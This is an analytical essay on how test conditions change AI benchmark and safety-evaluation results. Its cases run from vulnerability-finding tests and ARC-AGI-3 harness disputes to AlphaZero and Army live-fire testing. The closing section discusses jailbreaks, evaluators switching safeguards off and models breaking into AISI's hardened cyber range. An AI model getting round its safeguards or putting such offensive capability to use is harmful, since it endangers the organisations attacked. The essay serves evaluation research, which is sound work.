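A model that reports a flaw in every function will catch all the real ones, so testing it only on faulty code can't show whether it can tell faulty code from repaired code. Shortly after AISLE published its results, a reader, Chase Brower, said he had given one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and it had still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test, and on 9 April he added results for six models, each tested three times on both the faulty and the repaired function.

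The six models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty function, but they also reported a nonexistent flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired function. Three models made this mistake every time, and only GPT-OSS-120B never did. Across all six, a reported flaw was only 1.5 times as likely on faulty code as on repaired code, which is a weak likelihood ratio, and for the three models that always reported a flaw the ratio was 1.

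In the first test, those models had pointed to the right weakness and mostly calculated its size correctly, which suggests they weren't just guessing. But they couldn't tell whether a later check had made the code safe, and they invented incorrect technical arguments for why it hadn't. Fort conceded that the prompt had probably nudged the models towards finding something. He also argued that false alarms were why a good surrounding system mattered.

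AISLE had already given more than 25 models a short exercise in which harmless code resembles a classic database flaw. Several small models did better than large, expensive ones. GPT-OSS-120B got the exercise wrong, although it was the only model with a perfect record on the FreeBSD function. A model's result on one harmless example evidently does little to predict its result on another, and three runs on a single repaired function are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for real work.

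### Semgrep puts the search back

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, changed the inputs in the other direction. Semgrep, another security company, sells tools that scan code. It ran two experiments on the same two flaws, giving models the whole file that contained the faulty function in one and the function alone in the other. It tested five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were leading commercial models at the time, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep classed as open-source. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw in each experiment, for 160 attempts in all.

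The table counts the attempts, out of eight, in which a model gave the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of how the flaw worked.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function alone | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 8 |
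| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 attempts when given the whole file and in at least 56 of 80 when given only the function. The models, the flaws and the number of attempts stayed the same, so this is close to an ideal rerun, and it confirms that isolating the function makes the task much easier.

The exact numbers depend on the scoring. Semgrep had a higher grade for a complete explanation, which no model earned on FreeBSD in either form. On OpenBSD with the function alone, four of 40 answers contained all the elements of the flaw, but one of those, from DeepSeek, then described the code as safe. Gemini's row understates its performance. Given the FreeBSD function, Gemini identified the type of flaw all eight times but did not explain the detail Semgrep was looking for. AISLE asked only whether a model had found the flaw, and by that standard Gemini would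 probably have passed. Three of DeepSeek's eight answers on the FreeBSD function were blank, possibly because of the connection rather than the model.

Some models also came close when given the whole file. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight attempts, but only after naming a different bug. Qwen did much the same on OpenBSD. A programmer who read past the first item in each report would have found these models more useful than the table suggests.

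Semgrep accused AISLE of telling its models how the flaw worked. That goes further than Fort's own account, in which AISLE supplied the function's purpose and the origin of the critical value. Still, telling a model that an outsider controls that value gives it most of the hint it needs. Semgrep's prompt also contained a hint, because it asked the models to find "the vulnerability", which implies that one exists, and neither of Semgrep's experiments included repaired code. The models could therefore have scored high on the single function even if they were prone to the same kind of false alarms that Brower had noticed.

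The failures on the whole file also call for some caution. Semgrep said that this experiment followed Anthropic's method, and both did work file by file. But Anthropic's harness, as Fort describes it, also let Mythos form a hypothesis, run the program, see whether it crashed and try again. A model that only reads a file and answers a plain question has had much less elicitation. Its failure shows that reading the file once is not enough, but it might succeed with a better harness.

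### A full scan with cheap models

AISLE then built such a harness. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file in a project through the same steps. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. A second request asks a model to look for flaws and includes examples of common types. In further requests, models challenge each finding over several rounds and discard those that don't hold up. The models can search the rest of the project for a word or phrase, but can't run code.

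AISLE tested the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. It ran each of six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the unrepaired file and falsely reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of the six had also taken the earlier test with the function alone, so their results on the two tests can be compared.

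| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: false alarms after repair | Scanner on whole file: flaw found | Scanner on whole file: false alarms after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The scanner was the better detector even though it missed the flaw more often. With it, the three models together raised false alarms in one of nine runs, down from four, and detected the flaw in six of nine, down from nine. This supports AISLE's argument that the system around a model matters. It also answers the suggestion that small models could find the flaw only when given the relevant function in isolation, although with so few runs these rates could easily change.

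These tests counted only alarms about the known flaw. A scanner could pass the test on the repaired file and still raise a dozen false alarms about other parts of it, which someone would have to review. The scan of the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, gives a better idea of that workload. AISLE scanned about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines in ten hours, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in that line. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic checks. AISLE ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of other AI coding tools.

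Some were real. FreeBSD maintainer Rick Macklem confirmed a bug in the same part of the system as Mythos's showpiece bug and agreed to commit a fix. AISLE also reported what appeared to be a 26-year-old memory error in the networking code, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its seriousness when Fort wrote. Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were false alarms, so readers cannot calculate how much review each real bug required.

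Of all the experiments by the two companies, only this scan is strong evidence about discovery, because nobody knew beforehand where the new bugs were. It shows that a cheap model, a simple scanner and skilled reviewers can together find unknown bugs in a major operating system, though the system also used prompts that AISLE had tuned for memory errors in two related programming languages. The scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 bugs that AISLE had discovered earlier in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Fort expected it to miss many of the more complicated ones. The scan did not attempt to exploit the bugs.

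None of this shows how Mythos compares with the cheaper models, because neither company tested Mythos, which was available only by invitation. Their relative costs are also unclear. Fort estimated that GPT-5.4-nano was about 100 times cheaper than Mythos, but he had to guess Mythos's price, and his bill of under $100 for the weekend's work left out the reviewers' time. A fair comparison would give Mythos and its rivals the same harness, the same unfamiliar program and the same budget, and have every finding checked by people who didn't know which model had written which report.

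Everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic was promoting a restricted model, and AISLE concluded that the model mattered less than the system around it, which is what AISLE makes. Semgrep found that language models did better when conventional software first picked out suspicious places for them, a result it called "not unwelcome to Semgrep". These interests are a reason to check the results. AISLE published its prompts, the models' answers and the scanner itself, so a sceptic can repeat much of the work for a few dollars.

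### Puzzles without a solution

Changed inputs can also make a system look worse than it is. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out lengthy reasoning before they answer. The study gave the models increasingly hard puzzles and required them to list every move of a solution, with a single wrong move counting as failure. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models didn't really reason.

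Two of the four puzzles caused most of the trouble. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. In River Crossing, a small boat must carry pairs of people across a river, and certain people may not be together unless their own partners are present.

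Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as his co-author. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. A perfect reasoner would also have scored zero on them, so those failures were not evidence about reasoning. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but his point about River Crossing is mathematically correct.

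His other objection, that the answers for large towers were too long for the models to write, is partly right. Apple allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 and 13 need about 82,000, so a model could not have listed the moves for 15 disks however well it understood the puzzle. But eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, and the models were already doing badly at about that size. Apple also found that as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less working, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the tower hardly helped.

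Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did it easily. This avoids the limit on length but changes the task. The program is a standard textbook exercise, and a model can memorize it without being able to carry out hundreds of steps in a row. His result is good evidence that the models had learned the method, but Apple was testing whether they could follow it.

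Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). For the Tower of Hanoi, they had the models produce the solution a few moves at a time, so no single answer could reach the limit. The models still began to fail at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

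The second result is less impressive than it sounds. With that many pairs, the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then one pair can simply stay in the boat and ferry the others across, a pair at a time. Three pairs with a two-person boat need only 11 moves but take more thought, and Apple had reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models it tested, failed even at that. The impossible puzzles therefore don't account for every River Crossing failure. But they do invalidate Apple's graph as evidence of how performance falls with difficulty, because the number of pairs was already a poor measure of difficulty.

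The original finding holds in a narrower form, which is that reasoning models of early 2025, working without tools, became unreliable when they had to write out a few hundred dependent steps. The limit on length does not fully explain this. Even the narrower finding depends on the test conditions. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They gave a small model the strategy, asked for one move per request, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. Their result is compatible with Apple's because a model that makes one mistake in a few hundred steps can still get nearly every individual step right.

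The unsolvable puzzles were the most avoidable problem. Apple's simulator checked whether each move was legal, and a short search program run beforehand would have identified every puzzle that had no solution.

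## Extra computing, memory, tools and time

Testers can change a system's score without changing any of the puzzles. Faster hardware, more time, a better memory or a set of tools can each turn a failure into a success. In a dispute over two chess programs, the winner's developer answered most of the complaints by rerunning the match.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, Alphabet's AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Stockfish relied on rules that people had written and refined, while AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest.

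Both programs had exactly one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. Stockfish used 64 threads, which are parallel streams of calculation, and one gigabyte of hash memory, where a chess program stores positions it has already examined.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*. Stockfish has code that identifies critical moments and spends longer on them, which is useless if every move gets exactly one minute. Romstad added that the hash memory was far too small for so many threads, that nobody had tested Stockfish much with that many, and that the version was a year old. He expected many more draws under normal conditions, but he didn't claim that Stockfish would have won.

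The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had run on something like his laptop. He was wrong, because DeepMind used thousands of TPUs to train AlphaZero but only four to play the match.

Critics other than Romstad also complained that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored library of good first moves. Silver and colleagues had partly addressed this in 2017 by playing 1,200 more games from twelve popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of those games and lost 24.

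Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the rerun a year later in the journal Science, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost six. The team also played several shorter matches under other conditions. The size of the hash memory comes from the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

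| Objection | What DeepMind changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One minute for every move | Three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, for each program to divide as it liked | AlphaZero won the main match |
| Too little hash memory | 32 gigabytes instead of one | Same match |
| Too many threads | 44 processor cores, as in the world championship for chess programs | Same match |
| Old version of Stockfish | A separate match against the version of 13 January 2018 | AlphaZero won by about the same margin |
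| No opening book | A separate match against Stockfish with a strong book | AlphaZero won but lost more games |
| Special hardware for AlphaZero | AlphaZero kept its TPUs but had less time than Stockfish | AlphaZero won with a tenth of the time and lost with a thirtieth |

The rerun partly supported the objections. As Romstad had predicted, the share of draws rose, from 72% to 84%. If a draw counts as half a win, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to about 57%. That cuts its lead on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, from about 100 points to about 52. But AlphaZero still won, so the 2017 conditions had exaggerated its margin but had not determined the winner. Nobody can say which condition mattered most, because DeepMind changed several at once and had also trained AlphaZero again.

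The hardware objection is harder to answer. Stockfish can't use TPUs and AlphaZero's design doesn't suit ordinary processors, so no single machine would be fair to both. The time handicap is a reasonable substitute, because cutting AlphaZero's time to a tenth is much like giving it hardware a tenth as fast. AlphaZero still won. A critic who blames the hardware must therefore argue that AlphaZero's machine was more than ten times as powerful as Stockfish's. This is arguable because there is no agreed way to compare a TPU with a processor core.

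McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, considered the evidence conclusive, though he acknowledged that questions about hardware remained and that the newly released Stockfish 10 might do better. DeepMind and Alphabet had funded the research, and DeepMind had run every match itself.

### What ARC-AGI-3 let a model remember

In 2026 OpenAI complained, much as Romstad had, that a uniform rule, this time about memory, had disabled part of its system.

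*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. To set the human baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People could solve every game, while every leading AI model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March, according to The Decoder.

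ARC Prize deliberately used a plain harness with no tools. In July OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and described the problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On each turn, Sol reasoned privately about the game, then chose an action and wrote a brief note. The harness kept the action and the note but discarded the private reasoning, so on the next turn Sol had to work out the game again from the record. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so in a long game Sol lost its early moves too.

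A person in the same position could keep a notebook, but after every move they would forget anything they hadn't written down, and when the notebook filled up they would lose its first pages.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised conversations that grew too long instead of deleting their beginnings. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

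OpenAI ran this test on its own model, so it had an interest in a higher score. It turned the settings on one after the other and reported an improvement each time, but it published a score only for the two together, so readers can't tell which one helped more. The test still shows that Sol's low score was partly a result of what the harness threw away, because Sol had not become any better at reasoning between the two runs.

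### Two harnesses and six levels of effort

OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, and ARC Prize published two sets of results for it the same day, each from a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the plain one the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these are compaction and retained reasoning, which the testers can't read.

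ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The games came from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the developers' servers during a test. Costs are for a whole run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
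|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At each effort level, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter raised the score by between 36 and 80 points. Effort mattered much more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. Astra with its reasoning switched off and the adapter on scored 34 points more than Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

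Extra reasoning might still help a model with a good memory on harder games. The scores in the adapter column are all close to 100%, which leaves no room for it to show a benefit here. The small differences between those scores mean little, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each. On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

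If "none" in the bottom row means that Astra produced no private reasoning, there was none to retain, so most of the 61.5 points must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize, like OpenAI in July, did not publish a separate score for each memory feature.

The adapter runs cost between a third and three-fifths less than the Standard runs at every level. The adapter lets the model reuse its earlier work instead of working out the same game again on every turn, as it must with the Standard harness. The adapter also gives the model a short summary to read each time instead of a long record. ARC Prize found that when the model solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast overall.

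More reasoning made the adapter runs cheaper too, and maximum effort was the cheapest setting. A likely reason is that a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves, and so fewer paid requests. Astra's higher score therefore did not come from a bigger computing budget.

### 99.9% beside 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from the Standard harness.

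The comparison with Sol changes both the model and the harness, so it can't show how much better the new model is. The valid comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both without the adapter, which gives a gap of 55 points instead of 92. Astra gained the other 37 points from the adapter. OpenAI knew that Sol would have gained from it too, because it had published Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% five weeks earlier. That 38.3% can't go in the table either, because OpenAI measured it on the public games, not the Semi-Private ones.

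Astra is far ahead of Sol on either harness, so OpenAI could have reported a strong result without using mismatched figures. Many readers never saw the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

The claim that Astra plays as efficiently as people also depends on the adapter. ARC Prize found that Astra, at maximum effort and with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's announcement quotes ARC Prize's president on this result without naming the adapter.

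### Equal conditions or the customer's settings

OpenAI has a good case for testing with memory. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and summarise long conversations, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions that users of those products don't face. Using the same harness for every model isn't neutral, because it most hurts the models that have learned to rely on what it removes. Both chess programs similarly had one minute per move, but that rule disabled a part of Stockfish that its programmers had worked hard on.

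Another argument for the adapter comes from ARC Prize's own stated aim of testing people and machines by the same procedure. A model that forgets its reasoning after every action is at a disadvantage compared with the people who set the baseline, who could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier.

ARC Prize, on the other hand, wants to compare models, and a common interface makes it more likely that a difference in scores comes from the models. If each company brought its own harness, a high score might reflect the skill of its engineers. The Decoder reported that when ARC Prize and Duke University tried a harness handcrafted for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety also tests every model on a set of programming tasks with the same harness instead of the developers'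 own.

That example doesn't count against the adapter, though. OpenAI says its two settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, and Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Switching on a general memory feature, which any paying developer can do, doesn't solve part of the test the way writing a strategy for a particular game does.

ARC Prize's better argument is that deciding what to write down is part of intelligence. It thinks a future system with fully general, human-like intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. Astra's notes were already good. ARC Prize describes a compact code the model invented to record objects, rules and planned moves. Still, Astra earned less than two-thirds of the possible score, and only the Standard harness would show whether the next model did better.

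Each harness suits a different claim. The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with Sol or Opus 5. Comparing adapter scores would also be fair if every model ran with the features its own developer provides, but it would rank products more than models. The 99.9% is excellent evidence of what Astra can do, as long as the claim mentions the memory features. It is also the better starting point for predicting how Astra will perform in use, at least for customers who will have those features on. It is limited evidence even for them, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most paid work lacks.

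Tools make the same problem more serious. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% across 25 games with tools of this kind. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps), ran the test itself and compared the result with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%. The official run had no code tools and used the Semi-Private games. Strands probably used the public games, since ARC Prize offers 25 of them, so the two runs probably differed in both tools and games.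 If the result is right, it suggests that Opus 5 can solve the games with a computer, but it doesn't show that Strands' software is better than anyone else's. The test also couldn't rank good models if they all scored nearly 100%.

### Two results with labels

ARC Prize decided to publish both scores from then on and to label each with its harness. When the benchmark appeared, the official leaderboard included only results obtained without custom harnesses. The testing policy now lists the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter as separate conditions, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both. Under the policy, ARC Prize "may report" results this way, which doesn't guarantee an adapter score for every model.

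A label helps only if the people who quote the score include it, as with the marks on extended-time exam scores. In its launch table, OpenAI had already reduced this label to a footnote.

The Astra runs also seem to break the policy's cost limit. ARC Prize says that no single Semi-Private run can cost more than $10,000, and the leaderboard, according to its notes, shows only systems below that limit. All twelve Astra runs cost more, and the most expensive cost nearly five times the limit. ARC Prize disclosed the costs, but even the Standard runs did not meet its published rules. It ought to change the limit or explain the exception. ARC Prize also takes donations and free computing from AI laboratories. It says that donors have no influence over how it tests, and applying its rules consistently is the best way to prevent suspicion that they do.

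ARC Prize had already published two results for one OpenAI model in December 2024, when the disputed condition was the amount of computing. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of visual puzzles, within the $10,000 limit. With 172 times as much computing, which allowed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of six, it scored 87.5%. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 on the 400 public puzzles but that the price of the other was not disclosed. Both results were good evidence of what was possible, but neither reliably predicted how the product would perform. OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested, and the released model scored lower.

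### How far ordinary settings move scores

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because its games depend so heavily on memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, measured the effect of changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix real faults in software projects. The change moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Each harness has its own tools and instructions, so these figures include the effects of both.

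The wording of a question matters much less on simple tests. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and randomness settings, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch found no significant difference between the prompts, because a score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, so two runs could easily differ by six points by chance.

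The company that hosts a model can matter most to its score. Anyone may run an open model and sell access to it, so Epoch tested the same models on the same questions through different hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. The low scores came from hosting failures. Some hosts refused requests when they were busy, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores.

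That 40-point gap therefore mostly measures the hosts' reliability. It matters to a customer choosing a host, but it is very weak evidence about GLM-4.6. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, paid for the credits that Epoch used on its platform. Epoch nonetheless reported that Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. A tester who didn't know about this fault would have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference.

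The same change can have very different effects on different tests. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report that using its Responses API, the interface through which it retained Sol's reasoning, improves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Sol gained 25 points. This is probably because a programmer's files preserve most of the work from one step to the next, while a player has to remember the rules of an unfamiliar game. Anyone who objects to a harness should therefore support the objection with a rerun on the benchmark in question, because an effect measured on another benchmark may be several times too large or too small.

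Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available product for finding out what AI can do at its limit. It warns that tailoring the harness to each model encourages developers to tune it until the score rises. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its own scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It retested the most important models and removed the older results from the default graph so that nobody would attribute the gains from the upgrade to better models.

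## Safety tests made harsher than ordinary use

Giving a model extra computing and a better harness in a safety test can make it look dangerous, and its developer then objects that nobody uses it that way. On a benchmark, the same help makes the model look good, and the complaints come from rival developers.

A developer may be right that a safety test was harsher than ordinary use and still have no good objection to it. People run safety tests to find out what could go wrong, and gentle conditions can hide problems. For example, a crash test at walking pace reveals little about how well a seat belt works.

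Passing a test under harsh conditions is stronger evidence of safety than passing under gentle ones. In the 1980s the US Army had a vehicle that had passed some rather gentle tests.

### Firing at the Bradley

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carried soldiers into battle behind aluminium armour, along with fuel, missiles and ammunition. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer, monitored the Army's tests of it for the Defense Department. He wanted the Army to load a Bradley for combat and fire at it with the weapons the Army expected to face. He objected to tests on vehicles without fuel and live ammunition, because a fire or an explosion inside was the most likely way for one hit to kill everyone on board.

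The Army preferred to work up in stages, from pieces of armour to vehicles with inert loads, and to combine the results in computer models. When a Bradley burns out, the Army loses the vehicle and most of the evidence of where the fragments went. Engineers can measure the damage to an inert vehicle, repair it and fire at it again. But shots at inert vehicles can't show how often a hit sets off the ammunition, so the most important estimate had to come from the models.

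GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) largely supported Burton. It found that the first phase of tests did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, partly because the Army had set conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable. The monitoring official reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. He also wanted to score the tests by casualties per shot instead of damage to the vehicle. These measures can give very different results, because a hit that leaves the vehicle repairable may still kill the people in it.

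GAO still thought the tests gave some insight into the Bradley's vulnerability, and it recommended that the next report to Congress combine live firing with the Army's models. This partly supported the Army's method, but not its choice of where to aim.

GAO reported in November 1986 that the Army had begun a second phase that March, then suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department. GAO later testified that concerns about the Bradley had led Congress to order further tests in the 1987 defence authorization act. The same act created a general live-fire law, section 2366 of Title 10 of the US Code. It barred any new vehicle or weapon system with features to protect its users from going beyond low-rate production until testers had fired likely enemy munitions at it. The vehicle or system had to carry all the flammable and explosive materials it would carry in combat, and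 the tests had to focus mainly on casualties. The Secretary of Defense could waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Army could still test in stages, provided it completed all of them.

Realistic testing had a drawback, as the Army had warned. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) criticised the new plan for including too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to be statistically significant, and for again relying on computer models to analyse the results. A few realistic shots prove little. If a vehicle survived all five shots in a hypothetical test, the chance that a shot destroys it could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

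### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

If a model gives no dangerous help while its safeguards are on, testers can't tell whether it was unable to help or the safeguards stopped it. The Army had the same problem when it tested with inert ammunition.

The distinction matters because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past the safeguards, and a thief who copies the model can remove the filters altogether. A developer also needs to know what the model can do without safeguards to decide how strong they need to be.

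Strong elicitation and large computing budgets are justified for a similar reason. A determined attacker will build a good harness and pay for many attempts, so a test with one plain prompt is weak evidence of what the attacker would get. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. AISI has also found that raising the computing limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

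AISI's hardest hacking test combines such conditions. The test, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

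Several conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Other conditions held the models back. AISI described the results as a minimum because a better harness, a bigger budget or a human steering the model might improve them.

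The possibility claim therefore stands, qualified by the router mistake. The prediction about real companies is much less certain. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

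### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed official requirement. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities or being deceived by it. They must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include adjusting the computing power, tools and prompts, and training the model further.

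One set of test conditions will rarely match both misuse and ordinary use, so a developer probably needs at least two tests and should say which kind of use each one represents.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for evaluations that approximate everything the adversary OpenAI has in mind could get out of the model. To do this, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available harness.

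Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is less specific about method. It defines its thresholds by what a model can do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. But Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as one. A 2024 version of the policy told testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible and to test models without their safety mechanisms.

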